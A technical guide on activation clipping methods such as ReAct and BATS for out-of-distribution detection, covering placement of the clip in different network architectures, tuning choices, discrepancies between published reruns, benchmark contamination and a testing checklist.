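TFEM improved every average, but on the ResNet-50 with the energy score it was almost 12 points worse than BATS and also worse than ReAct (32.22%). The two scene collections account for about 85% of the gap to BATS. On Textures, TFEM was slightly better than BATS (38.24% against 38.90%). ReAct is therefore a reasonable first choice for a convolutional network without batch normalization, and TFEM is an alternative to test.

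The position of the clip is a more likely reason for the gap than the small sample. TFEM acts on the vector that enters the final layer, after ReLU and pooling have changed the distribution, so λ = 1 doesn't mean the same there as in a BN layer. Zhu and colleagues report only λ = 1, and tuning it might narrow the gap. With 1,500 images, the standard error of a unit's mean is only about 2.6% of its standard deviation, so the sample size is unlikely to be the main reason.

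### Networks with negative activations

GELU and SiLU are smooth alternatives to ReLU that can output small negative values. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet models, and eight of them have negative penultimate activations. The other two, a RegNet and a ResNet-152, use ReLU and have none.

The size of the negative values depends on what follows the activation function. SiLU never outputs less than about −0.28. EfficientNet averages SiLU outputs over the image, so any negative values that reach its final layer are small. ConvNeXt and ViT apply layer normalisation before the final layer, which rescales each input's vector to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies a learned scale and shift to each unit, so large negative values are common.

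Guglielmo and Masana compared methods on four such networks trained on ImageNet. Each cell shows average AUROC and FPR95, in per cent, over the OpenOOD test sets. All rows except AdaSCALE-L come from their main comparison, which used the best settings for each method. The energy score and RAS have nothing to tune here.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | ConvNeXt-T | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
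| Energy score alone | 72.35 / 88.48 | 59.36 / 93.29 | 69.36 / 83.03 | 76.76 / 72.29 |
| ReAct | 79.12 / 66.15 | 80.85 / 64.06 | 77.87 / 69.45 | 84.27 / 49.01 |
| DICE | 75.53 / 65.23 | 58.10 / 95.30 | 57.78 / 93.86 | 43.32 / 91.33 |
| ASH-P | 22.32 / 98.74 | 16.89 / 99.80 | 31.68 / 99.26 | 63.24 / 80.79 |
| ASH-S | 22.68 / 98.71 | 26.86 / 99.67 | 32.59 / 97.64 | 56.18 / 81.21 |
| SCALE | 68.64 / 89.52 | 65.22 / 76.53 | 60.10 / 84.32 | 59.05 / 79.70 |
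| AdaSCALE-L | 82.39 / 56.63 | 85.97 / 46.48 | 83.58 / 50.63 | 84.15 / 50.47 |
| RAS | 81.48 / 55.19 | 84.86 / 45.29 | 83.31 / 46.28 | 83.78 / 46.87 |

SCALE, which was the better starting point on the ImageNet ResNet-50, does worse than the plain energy score on three of these networks. It multiplies the activations by exp(Q/Qₚ), where Q is the sum of all activations and Qₚ is the sum of the largest ones. Q/Qₚ is at least 1 with ReLU, but it can fall below 1 or below 0 when some activations are negative. Suppose an input has activations of 3, 1, −0.5 and −1.5, and Qₚ counts the two largest. The ratio is 2/4 and the multiplier is exp(0.5), or 1.65. For activations of 3, 1, −2 and −3, the ratio is −1/4 and the multiplier is 0.78, so SCALE shrinks the activations when it should enlarge them.

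Layer normalisation causes another problem. Without the learned scale and shift, every vector would have a mean of 0, so Q would be 0 and the multiplier would be 1 for every input. Any variation in Q comes from the learned scale, which has no obvious connection to how familiar the input is.

The ratio can't be the whole reason for ASH's failure, because ASH-P doesn't use one and its results on ConvNeXt and ViT are as bad as ASH-S's. In a ReLU network the values that ASH removes are small, but after layer normalisation they include large negative ones. An activation of −2 with a weight of −1 adds 2 to a logit, and pruning removes that contribution. *CORE* (2026) similarly argues that ASH assumes most activations are near zero, which is not true of transformers. *CORE* reports near-chance results for ASH on a ViT, while Guglielmo and Masana's figures are far below chance, meaning that most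 OOD inputs scored above most ID inputs.

ReAct avoids both problems because it neither divides by a sum nor removes small values. With a limit of 2, the activations 3, 1, −2 and −3 become 2, 1, −2 and −3. Only the first changes, and its new value doesn't depend on the signs of the others. Unlike TFEM, ReAct leaves extreme negative values unchanged, but Zhu and colleagues did not compare the two on the ViT.

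ReAct improved detection on all four networks. It raised AUROC by 21 points on ConvNeXt-B and by 3 points on the ResNet-50, but ConvNeXt-B started much lower. Even with ReAct, ConvNeXt-B's AUROC (80.85%) is below the ResNet-50's without clipping (84.03%), although ConvNeXt-B classifies more ImageNet images correctly (83.74% compared with 76.17%). Replacing a network with a more accurate one can therefore make OOD detection worse, even with a well-tuned clip.

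Networks with the same name can differ just as much. Without clipping, Zhu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 92.28% for their ViT-B/16, while Guglielmo and Masana measured 72.35% for theirs. Guglielmo and Masana's test included harder OOD sets, and the two groups used different trained weights. A limit or result published for "ViT-B/16" may not apply to another set of weights.

### Finding the vector to clip

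In an ordinary classifier, the vector to clip is the input to the final linear layer. A library may split the model into a feature extractor and a classifier at a different point. The table describes the models as implemented in Torchvision, a widely used library of image models.

| Network | Input to the final linear layer | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Average-pooled ReLU outputs | Nothing unusual |
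| DenseNet | Average-pooled ReLU outputs | The features module leaves out the last ReLU and the pooling |
| MobileNet-v2 | Average-pooled outputs, none above 6 | The features module leaves out the pooling |
| ConvNeXt | Pooled values after layer normalisation | The classifier module includes the layer normalisation |
| Swin Transformer | Average of all normalised tokens | Values can be negative |
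| ViT | The normalised class token | The other tokens don't reach the final layer |

MobileNet-v2 uses ReLU6, a ReLU that caps activations at 6. ReAct still cut the network's average FPR95 by 17 points, so a cap fixed before training doesn't replace a cap set from ID activations.

In ConvNeXt, a clip placed before the classifier module would act before layer normalisation, which would then rescale the clipped vector and partly undo the clipping. A ViT divides the image into patches and represents each by a vector called a token. It also adds a class token and classifies the image from that token alone. Guglielmo and Masana therefore apply RAS to the class token. A clip should also act on the class token, with a limit computed from class tokens only.

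Some alternatives need more than this vector because they read the grid of values before pooling. *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that these methods don't apply directly to a ViT, which has no such pooling stage. Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt have one.

### Adding the clip in code

The library pytorch-ood takes the network in two parts. The first, the backbone, turns an image into activations, and the second, the head, turns activations into logits. Its ReAct class runs the backbone, applies the upper limit, runs the head and computes an energy score. The following steps suit that class or a hand-written version:

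1. **Split the network at the input to its final linear layer.** Put it in evaluation mode first, so that dropout is off and BN uses its recorded values.
2. **Check the split.** With an infinite limit, the two parts together should reproduce the original logits. This catches a missing ReLU or pooling step, but not a clip on the wrong side of layer normalisation.
3. **Store the activations of the ID images.** The library has a separate function that starts from stored activations, so one can try many limits without running the backbone again.
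4. **Compute the limit and pass it in.** Don't rely on the default of 1.0.
5. **Run the head twice on each new input.** Use the clipped activations for the score and, as Sun and colleagues suggest, the original ones for the label.

BATS needs a different change because it clips activations inside the backbone. One can replace the last BN layer with a truncated version or attach a function that clips the layer's output. Either option alters everything computed afterwards, so keeping the unclipped network's label requires a second run from that layer onwards, without clipping.

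The OpenOOD v1.5 results from Zhang and colleagues list the same in-distribution accuracy on ImageNet, 76.18%, for ReAct and the softmax score. These accuracy figures therefore don't show how many labels change when a system classifies from clipped activations.

### Running cost

Clipping the penultimate layer adds almost no computation. Guglielmo and Masana timed several methods on 10,000 inputs with an ImageNet ResNet-18. The energy score alone took 18.39 milliseconds per batch and ReAct took 18.63, an increase of about 1%. SCALE added 5%, and RAS, which has to sort the activations, added 6%. ODIN took almost five times as long as the energy score because it needs gradients.

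The second run of the head also adds little computation. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, it takes about 2 million multiplications, compared with about 4 billion for the whole network. ReAct stores one extra number, and TFEM stores two per unit, or 4,096 for a ResNet-50. Setting up the detector takes more effort, because it requires collecting suitable images, choosing the limit and repeating both steps whenever the network changes.

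### Segmentation and object detection

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so it has a vector of activations and a set of logits at each position. The pytorch-ood documentation lists ReAct as usable for both segmentation and classification, and the library's code can clip a map of activations as well as a single vector. The output is then a map of scores, and the user has to decide whether to flag single pixels or regions. The user should compute the clipping limit from per-pixel activations, because pooling has not averaged them.

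Object detectors locate and label several objects in one image, so each object needs its own score. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) adapted post hoc methods, including ReAct, to several detectors. A detector typically produces about 1,000 predictions per image and filters out most of them. The adaptation follows each architecture's filtering to link scores to the remaining objects. It makes sense to compute the clip limit from those objects too, since many discarded predictions cover only background.

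All the post hoc methods in *FindMeIfYouCan* worked with both versions of Faster R-CNN, a detector that computes a separate vector for each candidate region. With YOLOv8, the paper could test only the softmax, GEN and energy scores, because that network has no final fully connected layer and no hidden features that can be linked directly to a predicted object. Before planning to clip a detector, one should check that it computes a hidden vector for each object.

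### Text, audio and body movements

The same procedure works on text classifiers because they are similar enough to image classifiers. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023) reimplemented ReAct and seven other methods for RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model, with a fully connected classification layer on top.

The standard RoBERTa classifier in Hugging Face's Transformers library applies tanh just before its final layer, so every activation is already between −1 and 1. Clipping at 1.0, the default in pytorch-ood, would therefore change nothing. A lower limit would have some effect, but tanh has already compressed the extreme values that ReAct is meant to remove.

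*Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (2023) notes that all the post hoc methods it describes, except the softmax and energy scores, have settings that users must tune on held-out OOD data. In many deployed systems the OOD inputs aren't known in advance, so anyone clipping a text classifier's activations may have to choose the percentile without such data.

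Clipping is harder to apply to models that generate text. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that many OOD methods for images require a classifier, and that text generation depends on a sequence. A generator has a new activation vector for each token, and its "classes" are the entries in its vocabulary. Clipping would therefore give a score for each token, and the method would need a rule for combining them. A simple baseline described in *AP-OOD* averages the negative log-probability of the generated tokens, without using hidden activations. Higher values indicate less familiar text.

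*On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Bukhsh and Saeed, 2022) describes OOD detection for audio as largely under-explored. It uses distances to training examples in the network's feature space instead of clipping. A sound classifier with a final linear layer could use ReAct without structural changes, but the paper's results don't show whether it would help.

*Skeleton-OOD* (2024) applied ReAct to networks that recognise human actions from the positions of body joints. It kept the basic feature extraction and tried different post hoc methods, including ReAct alone and combined with DICE. The clip does not depend on the type of input, but its limit must still be set from the new network's own ID activations.

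## Testing a clipped detector

Published FPR95 figures for the same clipping method and architecture can differ by more than 10 points, depending on the images used to choose the limit, the images used for testing and implementation details. A good published result is a reason to try a clip, but the decision to keep it should be based on measurements of the network in use.

### Choosing images for tuning

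ReAct has one setting to tune, the percentile p, and BATS has the interval width λ. Tuning either one requires ID images and some stand-in for the OOD inputs the system will receive.

Sun and colleagues used images of Gaussian noise as a stand-in for OOD inputs. They tried seven percentiles for the clipping limit and kept the one with the lowest FPR95. This method requires no collected OOD images, but it assumes that clipping affects photographs of unfamiliar objects the same way it affects noise.

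*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares noise with two alternatives. One is adversarial images, which are ID images altered slightly to increase the classifier's error. They still show a familiar object, so they count as ID under the usual definition. Tuning a detector to flag them could make it reject slightly defective photographs of familiar objects.

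The other alternative simulates new classes using only the training data:

1. Remove some classes at random and train a new network on the rest.
2. Treat images from the removed classes as OOD inputs.
3. Repeat with other random choices, and find the setting with the best average AUROC across these networks.
4. Use that setting on the original network.

This method relies on future OOD inputs resembling the removed classes, so it suits a system whose main risk is a new class of a familiar kind. With ReAct, it is safer to carry over the percentile than the limit c, because activations in the new networks may have a different scale.

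The drawback is the amount of training it takes. Mondal and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 50 splits of CIFAR-10, partly to decide how many classes to remove. The number of classes removed hardly mattered for ReAct on ImageNet-200, where average AUROC was 87.54% with 10 removed and 87.51% with 20 or 40, so trying a single number would probably be enough.

A fourth option is to tune on a separate collection of OOD images, as Zhang and colleagues do in OpenOOD v1.5. They hold out 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images for the CIFAR benchmarks and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for the ImageNet benchmarks, then choose the setting with the best AUROC.

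### How tuning can leak knowledge of the test

Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work for choosing settings on the test images. The reported result is then the best of several attempts, and nobody can choose a deployed detector's limit that way. With BATS on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, for example, choosing λ to suit Tiny ImageNet would have hidden the loss on that set.

Some leakage can remain even when the tuning and test images are different. OpenOOD takes tuning images from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O, which also supply some of its test images. The tuning and test classes don't overlap, but images from the same source probably share a style. Results on a collection not used for tuning, such as SVHN, are better evidence of how the detector handles an unexpected kind of input.

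The table shows how the choice of tuning images affects ReAct. Each number is the average AUROC, in per cent, over the OpenOOD test sets.

| Network and ID data | Unclipped | Noise | Adversarial images | Removed classes | Separate OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.00 | 89.28 | 88.98 | 89.83 | 89.31 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.15 | 76.77 | 79.22 | 80.68 | 80.52 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-200 | 87.51 | 87.96 | 87.50 | 87.54 | 88.13 |
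| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.03 | 87.16 | 84.98 | 86.56 | 87.15 |

Noise worked as well as real OOD images on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 it produced a detector more than 3 points worse than the unclipped one. The loss varied by test set, with an AUROC of 84.95% on Textures but only 69.80% on CIFAR-10 and 66.34% on MNIST, so someone who tested the detector only on Textures would have approved it.

Methods with more settings can fit the tuning images more closely, and their performance drops more when those images are unrepresentative. VRA with three settings had an average AUROC of 68.66% on CIFAR-100 after tuning on noise, compared with 80.76% after tuning on removed classes. Mondal and colleagues also found that the ranking of detectors could change with the OOD set used for tuning.

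None of the four choices made ReAct better than the unclipped score on CIFAR-10, so the list of candidate settings should always include the option not to clip.

### When reruns disagree

Three groups have tested ReAct on the ImageNet ResNet-50 with the energy score, and their average FPR95s are within 1.3 points of one another. The results for individual test sets and for BATS differ more. All figures below are FPR95 in per cent.

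| Method and network | Tested by | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, ResNet-50 | Sun and colleagues | 20.38 | 24.20 | 33.85 | 47.30 | 31.43 |
| ReAct, ResNet-50 | Zhu and colleagues | 17.77 | 25.15 | 34.64 | 51.31 | 32.22 |
| ReAct, ResNet-50 | Gao and colleagues | 19.99 | 29.60 | 39.70 | 41.42 | 32.68 |
| BATS, ResNet-50 | Zhu and colleagues | 12.57 | 22.62 | 34.34 | 38.90 | 27.11 |
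| BATS, ResNet-50 | Gao and colleagues | 24.98 | 25.68 | 37.34 | 32.62 | 30.16 |
| ReAct, MobileNet-v2 | Sun and colleagues | 42.40 | 47.69 | 51.56 | 38.42 | 45.02 |
| ReAct, MobileNet-v2 | Zhu and colleagues | 37.08 | 53.13 | 54.15 | 42.45 | 46.70 |
| ReAct, MobileNet-v2 | Gao and colleagues | 45.27 | 53.29 | 61.04 | 41.13 | 50.18 |
| BATS, MobileNet-v2 | Zhu and colleagues | 31.56 | 41.68 | 52.43 | 38.69 | 41.09 |
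| BATS, MobileNet-v2 | Gao and colleagues | 50.63 | 57.36 | 64.46 | 40.00 | 53.11 |

The ReAct averages on the ResNet-50 are similar, but the results on Textures differ by almost 10 points. In the rerun of BATS on the same network, FPR95 doubled on iNaturalist but fell by 6 points on Textures.

On MobileNet-v2, BATS did 5.6 points better than ReAct in the BATS paper but 2.9 points worse in the rerun. The two BATS results are almost the same on Textures but differ by 12 to 19 points on the other datasets. Gao and colleagues also found BATS slightly worse than ReAct on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet (41.90% against 41.18%), though it was better on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

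Several differences could explain this:

- The groups may have used different trained weights for the same architecture.
- Zhu and colleagues set λ = 0.4 for MobileNet-v2, and the rerun may have used another value.
- Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus in their ImageNet networks.
- Gao and colleagues define BATS as a clip on the final features, whereas the original clips the output of a batch normalisation layer.
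- The test images may differ, since Zhu and colleagues describe drawing 10,000 images at random from each of three collections.

A matching unclipped baseline would normally help to narrow these down, but the rerun's figures for the softmax, ODIN and energy scores are identical to those in the ReAct paper, to the last digit. If Gao and colleagues copied them, the figures are not evidence about the network they used to test the clipping methods.

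The two groups' BATS results on MobileNet-v2 differ by 12 points, about twice the advantage BATS had over ReAct in the BATS paper, so they can't show which method is better for that network. Anyone choosing between the methods would do better to run both with the same weights and images.

### Near and far test sets

The table gives average AUROC in per cent on OpenOOD v1.5 for the energy score without clipping and with ReAct.

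| Network and ID data | Near-OOD, unclipped → ReAct | Far-OOD, unclipped → ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.58 → 87.11 | 91.21 → 90.42 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.91 → 80.77 | 79.77 → 80.39 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-200 | 82.50 → 81.87 | 90.86 → 92.31 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.89 → 77.38 | 89.47 → 93.67 |

ReAct improved far-OOD detection on three of the four networks, but it improved near-OOD detection only on the ImageNet ResNet-50, where the gain was about a third as large as the far-OOD gain. If a system is likely to receive inputs from new classes that resemble those it was trained on, an average dominated by far-OOD sets overstates how much clipping will help.

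The near-OOD average for ImageNet combines an improvement on NINCO with a mixed result on SSB-hard. In tests by Guglielmo and Masana, ReAct raised AUROC on NINCO from 79.70% to 81.73% and lowered FPR95 from 60.58% to 55.82%. On SSB-hard, AUROC rose by less than a point and FPR95 worsened slightly, from 76.54% to 77.55%.

A detector with a high benchmark average can still fail on some natural photographs. On the ResNet-50, BATS averaged an AUROC of 94.28% across the four usual sets but scored 64.48% on ImageNet-O.

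### Altered images of familiar classes

Standard tests compare clean ID photographs with images of new classes. In use, familiar objects may also appear blurred or in an unusual style. Zhang and colleagues include such images in what they call full-spectrum detection, which requires the detector to accept them. For ImageNet, they add corrupted photographs, artistic renderings and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs to the ID test images.

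Guglielmo and Masana report that, with the ImageNet ResNet-50, ReAct's average AUROC fell from 87.15% in the standard test to 73.64% in the full-spectrum test. The unclipped score fell further, from 84.03% to 66.67%, so clipping still helped. With ImageNet-200, ReAct's average fell from 88.13% to 60.86%, not far above chance.

A detector that passes the standard test may therefore produce many false alarms when a camera gets dirty or the light changes. If the system will receive such images, the test data should include them, and the developer has to decide beforehand whether the detector should accept or flag them.

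### Checking what a test set contains

An OOD test set may contain objects from the classes the model was trained on. Suppose a quarter of its images do, and the detector correctly accepts 95% of those. If it wrongly accepts 20% of the true OOD images, its measured FPR95 is 0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 20%, or 38.75%. A worse detector that wrongly accepts 30% of the true OOD images would have a measured FPR95 of 46.25%. The contamination raises both measured rates and shrinks the difference between them from 10 points to 7.5.

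A detector can also lower its FPR95 on Places by rejecting images that contain objects the classifier knows. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the images they sampled from Places. If ReAct accepted 95% of such images, its FPR95 on Places would be at least 56%, but Sun and colleagues measured 33.85%. Assuming that the sample is representative, ReAct must reject many of these images, perhaps because the familiar object is small or in the background.

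The losses on Tiny ImageNet are similarly hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 of its images because they overlapped with CIFAR classes. Zhu and colleagues don't mention removing any from their 10,000 test images. If they kept the overlapping images and the detector accepted 95% of them, those images would contribute about 11 percentage points to the FPR95, which was 15.18% for the unclipped CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

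How the test images are prepared also matters. Zhu and colleagues randomly cropped Tiny ImageNet images to 32 × 32 pixels, which can cut off part of an object. Without clipping, they measured an AUROC of 97.28%, while Guglielmo and Masana measured 88.80% with the same architecture, ID data and score. Cropping may not be the only cause, but test sets with the same name can clearly differ in difficulty.

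The best protection against such problems is to look through a few hundred random images from each test set, which takes an hour or two. For ImageNet classifiers, NINCO is a good choice because its makers have already checked its images this way. Its results deserve more weight than those from SSB-hard, which is heavily contaminated.

### Comparing FPR95 figures

Mixing the two definitions of FPR95 can create a large false difference. For the unclipped ResNet-50 on iNaturalist, Sun and colleagues report an AUROC of 89.95% and an FPR95 of 55.72%. Guglielmo and Masana report a similar AUROC, 90.63%, but an FPR95 of 31.30%.

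The likely reason is that Guglielmo and Masana used the OpenOOD software. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, whereas the ReAct and BATS papers count ID inputs. Figures can be compared fairly within each group, but not ranked together across the two groups.

### Variation between training runs

Two networks with the same architecture and training data can respond differently to a clip because they started from different random weights. The results below, from Guglielmo and Masana, cover three ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the mean AUROC (%) and standard deviation across the three networks.

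| OOD set | Unclipped | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.36 ± 0.58 | 85.93 ± 0.83 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88.80 ± 0.36 | 88.29 ± 0.44 |
| MNIST | 94.32 ± 2.53 | 92.81 ± 3.03 |
| SVHN | 91.79 ± 0.98 | 89.12 ± 3.19 |
| Textures | 89.47 ± 0.70 | 89.38 ± 1.49 |
| Places365 | 89.25 ± 0.78 | 90.35 ± 0.78 |
| Average | 90.00 | 89.31 |

ReAct lowered the average by 0.69 points, less than the standard deviation on most of the sets. Both scores came from the same three networks, so clipping could still have made each network slightly worse, even though the networks differ from one another. Checking this requires the change within each network, which can't be recovered from the published means.

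Clipping also made some results less stable. On SVHN, the standard deviation of FPR95 rose from 6.11 to 15.98 points, so a single run is not a reliable measure of ReAct's effect on that set.

Most ImageNet results come from a single trained network. The nearest substitute for several runs is Zhang and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-50s trained with different kinds of image augmentation. Across these networks, ReAct's near-OOD AUROC ranged from 76.70% to 79.94%, and its far-OOD AUROC from 91.59% to 93.70%. A change of training recipe could remove much of the difference between two published clipping methods.

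### Testing on the system's own inputs

The most relevant OOD images are those the system has received or could plausibly receive. A small set is enough to find a large problem, but not to choose between similar methods. If the true FPR95 is 30%, the standard error of the estimate is about 2.3 points with 400 OOD images and 0.5 points with 10,000.

The detection threshold τ is estimated from a sample, so the true acceptance rate can differ from the intended 95%. The difference is typically within about 0.7 percentage points when τ is set on 1,000 ID images and about 1.5 points with 200. Measuring the false-alarm rate on ID images that were not used to set τ shows whether the intended 5% holds.

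The clipped and unclipped detectors should score the same images, so that one can count the images on which they disagree. If, among 1,000 OOD images, the clipped detector flags 60 that the unclipped one accepts and accepts 40 that the unclipped one flags, FPR95 falls by 2 points. The standard error is roughly √(60 + 40) / 1,000, or 1 point, so the gain is probably real but could be close to zero. Testing each detector on a separate set of 1,000 images would roughly double the standard error.

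Developers can also convert FPR95 into numbers of alarms. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are OOD. At the usual threshold, the system raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 ID inputs. Based on the ReAct paper's average FPR95 for the ResNet-50, it catches about 69 of the 100 OOD inputs with clipping and 42 without. Clipping clearly helps here, but 88% of the alarms are still false. If people have to review each one, the developer may prefer a lower threshold and should compare the detectors there too.

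### A checklist

Each check below needs the final clip, the final weights and images that played no part in tuning.

| Check | Bad sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the unclipped energy score on the same network and images | No gain, or a gain smaller than its standard error | Leave the clip out, or try a method that suits the network better |
| Report FPR95 and AUROC for each test set, including a near-OOD set | The average improves but the most relevant set gets worse | Raise the limit or widen the interval; if the loss remains, drop the clip |
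| Measure ID accuracy using labels from the clipped activations | Accuracy falls by more than about a point | Take labels from the unclipped activations, and check whether the limit is too low |
| Repeat the test with slightly higher and lower limits | FPR95 changes sharply | Choose the higher limit and tune on more varied images |
| Repeat the test on several training runs | Clipping helps some networks and harms others | Tune and test each network separately, and repeat after every retraining |
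| Measure the false-alarm rate on fresh ID images | The rate is far from 5% | Set τ again using recent ID images, and look for changes in lighting, cameras or preprocessing |
| Compare results on the tuning and test images | The gain appears only on the tuning images | Use a method with fewer settings, or different tuning images |
| Inspect the OOD images that the detector accepts | Many show familiar objects | Remove those images and measure again |
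| Look for an AUROC far below 50% | Most OOD inputs score above most ID inputs | Check the sign of the score and the position of the clip before judging the method |
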